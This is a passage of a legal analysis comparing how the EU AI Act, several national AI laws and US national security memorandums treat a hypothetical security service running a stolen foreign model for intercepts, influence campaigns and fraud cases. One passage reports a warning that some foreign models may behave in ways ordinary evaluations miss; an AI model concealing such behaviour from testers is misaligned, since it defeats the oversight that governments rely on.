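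The wording does not limit the exclusion to the national security of member states, and the phrase "regardless of the type of entity" favours a broad reading. Recital 24, however, justifies the exclusion by the responsibility for national security that the EU treaty gives to member states. That reason does not apply to a foreign service working against them, so a court might refuse to let a hostile state rely on the exclusion.

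The influence campaign is the most likely of the three tasks to bring a foreign service under the Act. If State B uses its model to write posts for readers in France, it intends the output to have an effect in the Union, and Recital 22 refers to output that is "intended to be used in the Union". One could argue that the service itself uses the output, by posting it from abroad, and that French readers only see it. That argument is weaker here than under the Chinese Measures, which define users as those who generate content, because the AI Act aims to protect people in the Union even if they have never operated the system. If the Act does apply and the campaign falls outside the exclusion, the ban on harmful manipulation covers it in principle, but no EU authority could inspect the servers in State B.

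The Act does not cover a domestic fraud investigation in State B, but it may apply if State B's police send the results to colleagues in the EU. Article 2(4) exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation, provided that their country adequately safeguards people's fundamental rights. Market surveillance authorities responsible for law enforcement are to assess those safeguards. Under Recital 22, the EU police force that receives the results remains responsible for using them lawfully, though it may not know that a stolen model produced them.

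### Duties in force since the 2026 changes

A system can fall within the Act and still be subject to few duties, because the EU is introducing the rules in stages. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, cites missing technical standards as one reason the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Omnibus itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also cites delays in setting up national authorities.

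| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions, including harmful manipulation and crime prediction based solely on profiling |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the marking of AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
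| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

If the influence campaign fell outside the exclusion, the ban on manipulation and the marking duty would therefore apply to it in December 2026. The fraud case would be subject to the prohibitions, though it doesn't obviously break any of them. It would also be subject to a duty to support the AI training of staff. The Omnibus softened this duty, so providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of knowledge.

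The detailed requirements for high-risk systems might take even longer to apply to the fraud tool. Under the amended Article 111(2), they generally do not apply to a system that entered service before December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A service that started using the copied model to help the police today could therefore have more than three years to comply. This delay does not apply to the prohibitions.

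### The argument that the exclusion conflicts with EU case law

Some lawyers think that Article 2(3) is broader than EU law allows. Two judgments of 6 October 2020 support the argument. In *Privacy International*, the campaign group of that name challenged the way British agencies obtained communications data in bulk from telecoms companies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made communications companies keep data about their customers. Vogiatzoglou supplies every step below except the second, which comes from a passage that the Commission's guidelines quote:

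1. The Court interprets security exceptions to EU law strictly.
2. A member state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by taking a measure to protect national security, as the Court held in *Privacy International*.
3. Under *La Quadrature du Net*, the national-security exception covers only purely governmental activity. If a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies to those duties.
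4. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes national security activity regardless of who carries it out, private companies included.
5. The Court's case law forms part of primary law, the body of treaties and principles that ranks above ordinary EU legislation such as the AI Act.

If all five hold, the exclusion is too wide wherever private companies take part, and the Court could narrow it. In 2021, the year after the judgments, member states tried to add almost the same wording to a proposed law on electronic privacy, which suggests that they were deliberately trying to avoid the Court's distinction.

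The last step is the most doubtful, because in both cases the Court was interpreting privacy legislation that already regulated communications companies. A ruling that existing legislation covers those companies does not show that the EU must give every later law the same reach. The legislature can normally decide what a new law regulates, and it could have passed no AI Act at all. Constantino and van der Linden conclude from *La Quadrature du Net* only that the treaty did not require the EU to exempt national security from the AI Act, which leaves open whether the EU was free to do so. Vogiatzoglou opens her article by stating that the exclusion contravenes earlier case law, but later writes that it "arguably" does so.

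Even if she is right, a narrower exclusion would do little about the stolen model. The two judgments concern duties that states placed on private companies. A security service that runs a stolen copy on its own servers needs nothing from the developer or a cloud provider, which is close to the purely governmental activity that the Court left to member states. The case law could give more protection against a service that uses a hosted model, because a private company would be processing its requests.

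Private companies may still be involved in other ways. The service might hire a contractor to install the weights, or it might get the messages from a telephone company. In the fraud case, the records come from banks. The judgments matter more for these data sources than for the model.

### What data protection law and the Charter still cover

Article 2(7) leaves the EU's data protection and privacy laws in place. The General Data Protection Regulation covers most processing of personal data, and the Law Enforcement Directive covers processing by the police. Both exclude national security, but case law also limits these exclusions.

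Whether EU law applies to intercepted messages depends largely on how the service obtained them. If it ordered a telecoms company to hand them over, EU law applies to the order and to the company's compliance with it. So does the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and personal data. If the service tapped a cable with its own equipment, EU law probably does not apply. Vogiatzoglou takes a broader view, under which data protection law applies to the processing of any data that private companies or the police originally collected. That would cover much of what a modern service analyses. The judgments support this view more clearly for the company's handover of data than for the agency's later processing of it.

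The police remain subject to the Law Enforcement Directive when they give bank records to the service in a fraud case. A data protection authority could ask whether the transfer was necessary and secure and who else saw the records, and could learn from the answers that the service used AI. But these laws protect the people in the records and do not give the authority a general mandate to investigate whether the service stole the software.

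The European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU member state and, unlike the Council of Europe's newer convention on AI, does not exclude national security from its scope. A person whose messages the model sorted could rely on it if they found out about the sorting. National law may add other limits. Constantino and van der Linden cite as an example the Dutch intelligence law of 2017, which requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithmic models. They compare this with the AI Act's requirements on human oversight and accuracy, but warn that other member states may not have equivalent rules.

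### Who would police the boundary

National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of the Act against deployers. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems built on general-purpose models, but only where the same provider or corporate group developed both the model and the system. In the example, a company in State A developed the model and the service built the system, so the AI Office would not be responsible for the case. National authorities also remain responsible for systems that law enforcement authorities provide themselves.

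The Act gives these authorities powers over systems that fall within it. Article 2(3) does not require a service to notify anyone that it relies on the exclusion, or to keep a public record of its reasons, so the service is the first to decide whether the exclusion applies. An authority that disagreed could cite the Court of Justice's statement that invoking national security does not by itself make EU law inapplicable, but the service would probably refuse access, and a national court might have to decide. That court could ask the Court of Justice what "exclusively" means, but would still need to find out what the service had done.

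Vogiatzoglou expects the Commission and national authorities to oversee the exclusion until a case reaches the Court, and expects approaches to vary by country. She cites the scandal over Pegasus, a commercial spyware program, as a case of governments using national security to resist EU scrutiny. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, a 2026 commentary, raises the question of who decides where civilian AI ends and military use begins, a decision the Act assigns to nobody.

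No court had ruled on Article 2(3) when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024. Two months later, the European Commission still had to rely on cases about data retention, road safety and the Polish judiciary to explain the exclusion. Authorities have had little time to test the exclusion, because general enforcement began only in August 2026 and several countries were late setting up their authorities.

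The amended Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain documents that the Act requires. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which can demand the documents from the provider or deployer. But a service that believes its system is excluded will not have written them. Discovery is more likely in the fraud case, because police files and court proceedings exist whether or not the service thinks the Act applies. If the police file mentioned a system, a judge who asked how the police found the suspicious transfers could prompt an inquiry into it.

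## Exclusions in other AI laws, and the arguments for and against them

Other lawmakers have also kept security services out of general AI laws. South Korea and Vietnam leave the excluded activity entirely outside the law, and Brazil's bill does the same for defence. Italy attaches conditions to its exclusion, as does the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Japan's law appears to have no exclusion.

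| Law | Treatment of national security | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Full exclusion | AI "developed or used solely for national defense or security purposes" |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026 | Full exclusion | Activities "dedicated solely to national defense, security, and cipher purposes" |
| Brazil's AI bill, as the Senate approved it in December 2024 | Full exclusion, but for defence only | Systems developed and used solely for national defence |
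| Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025 | Exclusion with remaining duties | "Excluded from the scope", but with respect for constitutional rights |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Exclusion with remaining duties for security, full exclusion for defence | A party "shall not be required to apply" it to national security |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Silence | None |

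### South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil

English summaries of South Korea's exclusion differ in wording that matters for a stolen model. The Taiwanese university NYCU gives the phrase as "developed or used", as in the table. Chambers' *A New Era for AI* has "developed and used", and Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* mentions only use. In the example, a company in State A developed the model for its own business, and State B's service uses it for intelligence. If a security purpose at either stage is enough, the Act does not cover the intelligence work. If the law requires one at both stages, the exclusion can never apply to a model developed for commercial use, however secret its later use. The first reading is more plausible, because under the second the Act would cover almost every commercial model that the defence ministry bought.

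The exclusion covers only the AI that a presidential decree specifies, so the government can widen or narrow it without going back to parliament. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the decree took effect with the Act, and the government amended it in July 2026.

A Korean service would have few duties even without the exclusion. The Act's main obligations fall on businesses that develop and provide AI systems or offer products and services based on them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) lists no prohibited uses and a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $21,000). The stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes biometric analysis for criminal investigations but not the search of bank records. The fraud case,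 which might be high-risk in the EU, would therefore probably not be high-impact in South Korea unless a decree added it.

Vietnam's exclusion refers to "security", not only national security, in the government translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Ministry of Public Security runs the police as well as much of the country's intelligence work, and could argue that a fraud investigation is a security matter. It could more easily claim the exclusion for sorting intercepted messages, especially if it has to decrypt them first.

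If the exclusion did not apply, Article 7 would forbid misusing or misappropriating AI systems to break the law or infringe other people's legitimate rights. This comes closer to a ban on using a stolen model than anything in the EU's list of prohibited practices. But an inspector would find it hard to prove the theft. Article 28 requires organisations to hand over technical files, logs and training data, subject to the law on state secrets. However, a provider accounting for a high-risk system under Article 14 need not disclose "parameter sets", the weights that an inspector would want to compare with the original model's.

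The Brazilian bill could treat two services differently even if they do the same work. Military intelligence fits the bill's exclusion for national defence, but Brazil's main civilian intelligence agency is not part of the armed forces. Unless a court read "national defence" broadly, the law would cover that agency when it used the copied model to sort messages. Brazil was still legislating when Schwab and colleagues published their survey in August 2026, so Congress could change this.

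### Conditions in Italy and the Council of Europe convention

Article 6 of Italy's AI law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), defines its exclusions by both body and purpose. It exempts the intelligence agencies when they pursue national security under the 2007 law that governs them, the armed forces when they act for national defence, and the security work of the national cybersecurity agency. It exempts the police only when they pursue listed crimes for reasons of national security, so an ordinary fraud investigation remains subject to the law.

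The excluded bodies must still respect the rights and freedoms in the constitution. They must also comply with Article 3(4), under which the use of AI may not harm democratic political life or expose democratic debate to unlawful interference by anyone. If an Italian service used AI to sway a debate in Italy by posting as invented citizens, that would be hard to reconcile with the law. Posts aimed at readers abroad would be easier to reconcile, because the article protects the sovereignty of the Italian state and the rights of citizens.

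Article 6 also requires AI developers to use data and processes whose accuracy, reliability and transparency they can guarantee. A service that copied a finished model's weights could argue that it had developed nothing, but this would be less convincing if it had retrained the model.

A later regulation is to set out how these duties apply to the intelligence agencies. The 2007 law allows such regulations to depart from the normal rules on publication, so the public may never read this one. The agencies could also cite Article 3(5), which provides that the AI law creates no obligations beyond those in the EU AI Act.

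The Council of Europe convention binds states, which must implement it through their own laws. Article 3(2) lets them exclude activities "related to" the protection of their national security interests. This wording is broader than the EU's "exclusively", because a system that the police also use can still be related to national security. The excluded activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. Those human rights obligations would bind the state anyway, so this condition adds little, but it stops a government from citing the convention as permission to ignore them.

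Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention unconditionally, because the organisation's statute excludes defence from its work. The government in the example would have to meet the condition in Article 3(2) if its service were civilian, but could argue that no part of the convention applied if the service were military.

### Japan's law and unpublished rules

Japan's Act has no risk categories, prohibited uses or penalties, and the only sanction the Future of Privacy Forum identifies is public naming. The Act requires businesses to cooperate with the government's AI policies and the state to issue guidelines. A security service has little reason to seek an exclusion from such a law, and the lack of one does not give anyone a useful way to challenge the service's use of a stolen model.

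Published laws also give an incomplete account, because security services often work under unpublished rules. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, including Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and found exclusions comparable to the EU's in other countries, but they deliberately left out defence and national-security rules. For civilian AI, they recorded a rule as absent only after searching official gazettes, legal databases and ministry websites, and they checked the results with an outside expert. They could not do the same for security services, because a researcher who finds no rule in the public record cannot tell whether a secret one exists. Any count of these rules would therefore have been systematically incomplete.

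Because of this uncertainty, critics cannot infer from a full exclusion that a service has no rules on AI. Likewise, a government that defends the exclusion by pointing to strict internal rules is asking the public to trust documents it cannot read.

### How national security entered the EU exclusion

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Later that year, Slovenia chaired the member states' negotiations in the Council and produced a compromise text that added national security to the exclusion.

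The text gave a different reason for each exclusion. For the military, it described public international law as a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. For national security, it cited the treaty article that makes each member state solely responsible for national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper endorsed by seven other civil-society groups, criticised both. For example, it asked whether a "military purpose" included recognising faces and emotions during a humanitarian mission, which involves no lethal force.

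The group wanted to limit the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It opposed a blanket exclusion for national security and proposed that any exemption be strictly necessary and proportionate and leave other EU law intact. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 also excluded only military purposes. But the governments secured the exclusion for national security in the final negotiations.

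Statewatch's *Automating Authority* says France played a key role in weakening the Act's safeguards and describes lobbying by an informal group of senior police officers. A document Statewatch obtained credits this lobbying with "important changes in the Council position". The changes it lists concern matters such as the definition of AI, fingerprinting and exceptions for law enforcement. This is good evidence that the police influenced the Act, but it does not show who asked for the national-security exclusion.

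### Who is responsible for national security

Governments defended the EU exclusion mainly by arguing that national security is the member states' responsibility. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law replied that the Act was meant to set minimum rules for AI systems and would not interfere with security policy. It called the requirements very basic, since they mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure and works as specified. A service required to use an accurate translation tool, for example, would still decide whose messages to read. The group also pointed out that member states already share power with the EU over other internal security matters.

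This reply works well for technical standards but less well for the rest of the Act. A ban on certain kinds of biometric surveillance limits the methods a security service may use, and an inspection lets an outside authority see its operations. A government can reasonably regard both as interference in security policy.

The treaty argument concerns only whether the EU or its member states should make the rules. It does not justify exemptions for the security services in South Korea or Vietnam, where no higher legislature could make the rules instead. Defenders of those exemptions have to argue that the executive should direct intelligence work without interference from a general regulator. But parliaments in many countries already regulate interception and surveillance, and Italy's parliament attached duties to its exclusion. The executive has a better case for putting the rules in a separate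 intelligence law, but that does not justify having no rules on AI at all.

### Whether disclosure would reveal methods

AI laws often require public registration, technical documentation and reports of serious incidents. An entry in a public register could help a suspect or a foreign service work out how an agency finds people and avoid detection.

A law can deal with this risk without a full exclusion. Vietnam's law requires state bodies that run high-risk systems to assess their impact and publish the report, except for state secrets and other protected information. The EU Act requires high-risk police systems to be registered in a non-public part of its database. Statewatch objects even to this, arguing that secrecy about how the police investigate crime increases impunity.

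Defenders of exclusion can answer that even a partial record may reveal a lot. An experienced foreign service could need only the date of a filing or the name of a supplier, and each additional reader might leak the file. These are good reasons to restrict access to a few people with security clearance, but they do not justify withholding the file from everyone outside the service.

### Clearance and expertise

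Most civilian regulators have few staff with security clearance and little experience of intelligence work. An official who ordered a service to switch off a system might not understand what the service would miss without it, and in an emergency people could die because of the mistake.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argued that police and intelligence work overlap too much to divide in this way. It said developers do not build one system for organised drug crime and another for bomb threats. It also argued that a regulator able to supervise AI in serious criminal investigations, which also depend on informants and secret surveillance, should be able to learn to handle intelligence files.

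A government can choose a regulator with experience of security work. Under Italy's AI law, the national cybersecurity agency, which already protects national security in cyberspace, supervises and inspects AI systems. But a regulator that works closely with the intelligence services may be less willing to challenge them, and Article 6 excludes the agency's own security work from the law.

Knowledge of AI does not qualify anyone to judge whether an intelligence operation is justified, but most of the duties in an AI law do not require that judgement. A technical inspector can check whether a system keeps proper logs or makes frequent errors without deciding whether the service has chosen the right targets.

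### Whether other law is enough

Defenders of these exclusions also point out that security services remain subject to other rules. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, told Tech Policy Press that defence systems must meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". On this view, products are checked before the military buys them.

Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX was sceptical because military AI keeps changing and would need continuous monitoring. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi objected that if regulators first see a system when it moves from military to civilian use, they can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the model. Both men were discussing military systems that later enter civilian life, but Slijper's objection applies equally to a system that stays within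 a security service.

Other laws and guidelines can also provide weak safeguards on AI. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report by Korean civil-society groups, describes guidelines under which public bodies need only "strive" to let people refuse an AI service, object or ask for an explanation. The guidelines cover electronic government services, but not all the AI that public bodies use in their own work. South Korea had no central record of the systems in use, and a 2021 draft guide on AI in the public sector was still not official policy at the end of 2024. The report describes the exemption for defence and national security as controversial.

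A government could reply, correctly, that surveillance law protects people at a more important point, because it decides whether a service may read their messages at all. No AI law can replace a warrant, but a warrant does not prevent or correct a mistranslation that makes an innocent person a suspect.

### The arguments applied to a stolen model

The secrecy argument is strongest when the model is stolen. If a service licenses a commercial model, disclosing the model's name may be harmless, and only the details of its use need protection. If the model is stolen, disclosing its name is enough to reveal the break-in. The developer in State A could then close the flaw that let the thieves in or look for an insider who helped them, and State A could expel State B's diplomats. Leaving the name out of the file might not be enough, because the developer could perhaps recognise its model from a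 description of its size and test results.

Secrecy also means the service does not have to answer for the theft. The need for secrecy is a reason to withhold the file from the public and from State A, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a cleared reviewer in State B, who has no interest in warning the company.

State B's government can reasonably argue that the decision to carry out a break-in abroad belongs to the executive. An AI law would seldom regulate that decision, because it governs AI systems rather than the operations used to obtain them. The government's argument is weaker once the service lends the model to detectives, because State B's parliament may already have decided how the police should use AI.

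The argument about expertise is correct on one point, since an inspector normally can't confirm that a model is a copy without comparing it with the original, which is out of reach in State A. But the inspector could still test how well the model translates, or how often it marks the wrong messages, without knowing where it came from.

The claim that somebody checked the product before purchase fails here because the service did not buy it. The service held no tender to compare suppliers and had no contract requiring the developer to prove that the model worked. State B could still apply operational standards by testing the copy itself, but without the developer's help. If State A's company found that the model adds false details when translating a rare dialect, it could warn its customers or send them a corrected version. The service would have to discover the fault itself, possibly after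 an analyst had relied on a faulty translation.

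## Rules the United States sets for its own security agencies

The United States has no general federal AI law, so its security agencies have not needed an exclusion from one. Presidents have instead used national security memorandums, which are written orders to departments and their heads, to tell the agencies how to use AI. Congress has added a few bans on particular foreign models.

The executive writes a memorandum of this kind for its own staff and can withdraw it without anyone else's approval. It binds officials because their superiors can discipline them for ignoring it, but outsiders normally can't enforce it. Unlike the AI laws of China and the EU, it applies directly to secret intelligence work.

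### The 2024 memorandum and its framework

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. The memorandum, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), covered the intelligence agencies, and other agencies when they used AI in a national security system, which is broadly a government computer system for intelligence, military operations or classified information. The detailed rules were to go into a separate document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It was the counterpart of rules that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, had written for civilian uses of AI.

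NSM-25 required the framework to prohibit uses of AI that posed unacceptable risks and to set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks, for example to privacy, civil liberties, safety or international norms. Before and during such a use, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, check the quality of the data, test the system, reduce unlawful discrimination, train and supervise the operators, and monitor the results. Agencies could waive these practices under procedures they set up themselves.

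Each agency also had to have a chief AI officer and a governance board, and its privacy and civil liberties officials were to report their findings to the agency's head and to oversight officials. Each year the agency had to update an inventory of its high-impact uses and AI systems and send the updates to the president's national security adviser.

If an American service had used a stolen model to sort intercepted messages in 2025, that use would probably have counted as high-impact, at least where analysts relied mainly on the model's selection to decide whom to watch. The service would then have had to list the use in its inventory. NSM-25 did not require the entry to include the model's origin, but the adviser would have had a reason to ask about it.

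NSM-25 discussed theft only as a threat to American companies. It listed model weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that would greatly help a rival reproduce a model, and it ordered agencies to protect American AI from foreign spies. Its public part had no equivalent rule about American agencies copying foreign weights.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, after about nineteen months. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), applies to the "national security enterprise". This consists of the Defense Department (which the administration also calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems or have a national security role. Its policy has four pillars:

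- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to AI and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. Where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they may customise AI or develop it themselves.
- Assurance: agencies must test their AI and make sure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. No company or adversary may be able to switch off, degrade or materially change a system on which a mission depends without the government's approval.
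- Accountability: the use of AI must respect the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law, and the heads of agencies and military commanders answer for this.

Analysts therefore answer through the chain of command to the agency's head, who answers to the president. This is useful because the agency's head knows what an operation is for and can stop it at once. In the example, however, the official who approved the break-in might also be responsible for checking that the service used the stolen model lawfully.

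Section 3(b), which followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy in the four pillars. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. An agency that used a stolen foreign model would have no contract with its developer, so this procedure would not require it to tell the advisers.

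Section 7(c) provides that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its officials. NSM-25, issued under the previous president, had nearly the same clause. A person whose messages a faulty model had marked as suspicious could not sue the agency for failing to test the model as the memorandum requires. They would need to rely on the Constitution or a statute, and would first have to find out what had happened.

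### The governance policy due in September 2026

NSPM-11 leaves most of the detail to later documents. Section 3(c) gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including implementation and reporting requirements. The policy should be as consistent as appropriate with OMB's current rules for other government systems. A classified annex to the memorandum was due the same day.

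The policy does not appear to have become public by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence of delay because the committee can put a policy into force without publishing it. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a companion order on cybersecurity signed on 12 June, the committee's secretariat distributes guidance through a portal for agencies on unclassified, secret and top-secret systems. The policy could be in force and posted there, or officials could still be drafting it.

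NSM-25 required officials to publish its framework as far as feasible, and departments to do the same with their own guidance. NSPM-11 contains no such requirement for the governance policy. Its public text therefore shows that the White House ordered rules on AI, but not whether those rules restored any of the earlier prohibitions or minimum practices.

The committee has a chair from the National Security Council staff and four members, who represent the Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence (who coordinates the intelligence agencies), OMB and the National Security Agency (NSA). All agencies with national security systems must obey its directives. This gives the committee power over an agency that ignores a rule, but three of its four members come from the defence and intelligence establishment it governs.

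### Whether NSPM-11 reaches a foreign model

NSPM-11 has no general ban on foreign models. The pillar on adaptation mentions open-source AI without limiting it to American developers, so an agency could cite that pillar when downloading an open-weight model from France or China. A stolen model fits less easily, because the agency neither bought it nor received it under an open licence. After connecting the copy to its own databases, the agency could perhaps call the result an internally customised system, but the public text does not address this case.

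The duty to test applies to "all AI technologies adopted", wherever they come from. A stolen copy on an isolated server would meet one part of that duty unusually well, because the developer could not switch it off. Testing for hidden faults would be harder. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

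The accountability pillar contains one limit that depends on the nationality of the AI. Its first sentence forbids agencies to develop or use "American AI technologies" to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Read literally, this does not cover a model from State A. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary, omits "American" and describes the rule as covering AI in general. Officials may understand it that way too.

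The gap matters less for surveillance than for the other two items. Unlawful surveillance remains unlawful whatever software an agency uses, and the next sentence requires every use of AI to respect constitutional protections. "Ideological bias" has no separate legal meaning, so an agency that wanted to use a foreign model to produce slanted material could rely on the literal wording.

### The order to collect foreign AI

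Section 4(e) comes closest to covering the theft, which is the first step in the example. The White House ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. The order covers the whole "AI technology stack", which the memorandum defines to include chips, data and "AI models and systems".

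A foreign company's unreleased weights could therefore be a collection target. The section sets a priority, while other laws and orders determine which methods an agency may use. It does not mention weights or authorise theft, and collection can also mean reading papers, buying products or downloading open models. But it would be hard to argue that an American service acted against the president's AI policy by copying a threatening foreign model.

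Engineers who run a copied model to measure how well it writes malicious code are analysing foreign technology, as the section requires. But if analysts use the same copy every day to translate intercepted messages, the agency has adopted it, and the rules on testing and accountability apply. No clause requires a new decision when a model moves from study to daily use. The model could also spread further under Section 4(f), which orders the agencies to start joint exchanges of data and models for shared missions.

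The same memorandum orders the agencies to help American companies protect their models, including from malicious distillation. The government thus treats the copying of American models as a threat while making the collection of foreign ones a priority. Intelligence services have long worked this way, and the two policies are consistent from the government's point of view. Foreign developers therefore cannot expect these rules to protect them.

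### Statutory bans on models from adversary countries

Congress has directly restricted some foreign models. Two bans are in the annual defence law for fiscal year 2026, and AGORA reproduces them as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* and *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. The Department of Homeland Security imposed a third restriction by order under a 2018 supply-chain law. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) describes the order from the official notice.

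| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, mandatory part | Defense Department, and contractors in their work for it | AI from DeepSeek, from its backer High Flyer, and from firms linked to High Flyer | Case-by-case waivers for research, testing, counter-terrorism, counter-intelligence, other military operations and critical missions |
| Section 1532, optional part | The same, if the Secretary of Defense issues guidance | AI from other listed or adversary-linked companies that the Secretary considers a risk | The same waivers |
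| Section 6604 | Intelligence agencies and their contractors, on national security systems | The DeepSeek application and any successor | National security purposes and research |
| Homeland Security order, dated July 2026 | Civilian agencies, but not their national security systems or compartmented intelligence systems | DeepSeek products, and other products developed with them | On request |

Section 1532 only requires the Secretary of Defense to "consider" guidance against companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that its mandatory ban does not cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) overstates the ban by describing it as also prohibiting systems from those countries. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the American standards institute NIST identified a model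 from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. A military intelligence unit could use that model without a waiver unless the Secretary had issued guidance against it.

Section 6604 also binds the civilian intelligence agencies, including the CIA, which is not part of the Defense Department. But it covers the DeepSeek "application" or a successor "application or service", and does not mention the model or its weights. If an agency ran the weights on its own server through its own interface, its lawyers could argue that it had never used the application. The section's title refers just to DeepSeek, which supports a broader reading.

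The exceptions probably matter more than the definition. The Director of National Intelligence must write standards for removing the application and include an exception for "national security purposes". Almost everything an intelligence agency does has such a purpose. The director could limit the exception to specific needs, such as studying how Chinese agencies use the model, or make it so broad that little of the ban remains. Either way, the statute requires measures to reduce the risks wherever an exception applies. Section 1532 likewise requires the Secretary to mitigate the risks of each waiver, as far as the Secretary considers necessary.

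The director could also ban foreign models without a new statute. The 2018 law lets the director and the heads of the Defense and Homeland Security departments issue exclusion orders, according to JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. In 2025, the director's office issued one against the software company Acronis. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) explains that the order barred the intelligence agencies from using any Acronis product and required them and their contractors to remove existing ones.

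Some members of Congress want a broader statute. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar promoted his No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems. The bill had not passed when he issued the statement in October. LawAI reports that drafts of the next annual defence law also contain provisions on AI procurement and on adversaries' AI.

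All these restrictions protect American agencies from foreign software that might leak data or contain hidden faults, but they do not protect the foreign developer from theft or the people whose data the model processes. If State A in the example is an ally, none of the restrictions applies. If State A is China and the company is DeepSeek, the mandatory part of section 1532 applies even to a stolen copy, because it covers AI that DeepSeek "developed", however the department obtained it.

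A ban also works only if officials can recognise the model. The House committee points out that someone can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. An agency could therefore break the ban by accident if it buys a contractor's tool containing such a model. In a covert operation, the few people who know the model's origin may have good reason to leave it out of the records.

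### Lost safeguards or continuity

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as a way to give soldiers and intelligence staff advanced AI while ensuring responsible use. Four days after the signing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum tells agencies to respect rights but gives them little guidance on how to do so. EPIC contrasted this with the earlier framework, which set out prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices.

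EPIC also criticised the repeated references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections extend to many non-citizens in the United States. The memorandum offers even less protection to foreigners abroad, who would write most of the messages in the example.

Two former officials were more favourable in their separate assessments for *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argued that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He pointed to the plans for standard testing methods, a test range, and systems that operators can shut off when they go wrong. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change, since both presidents held human commanders responsible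 for the use of AI.

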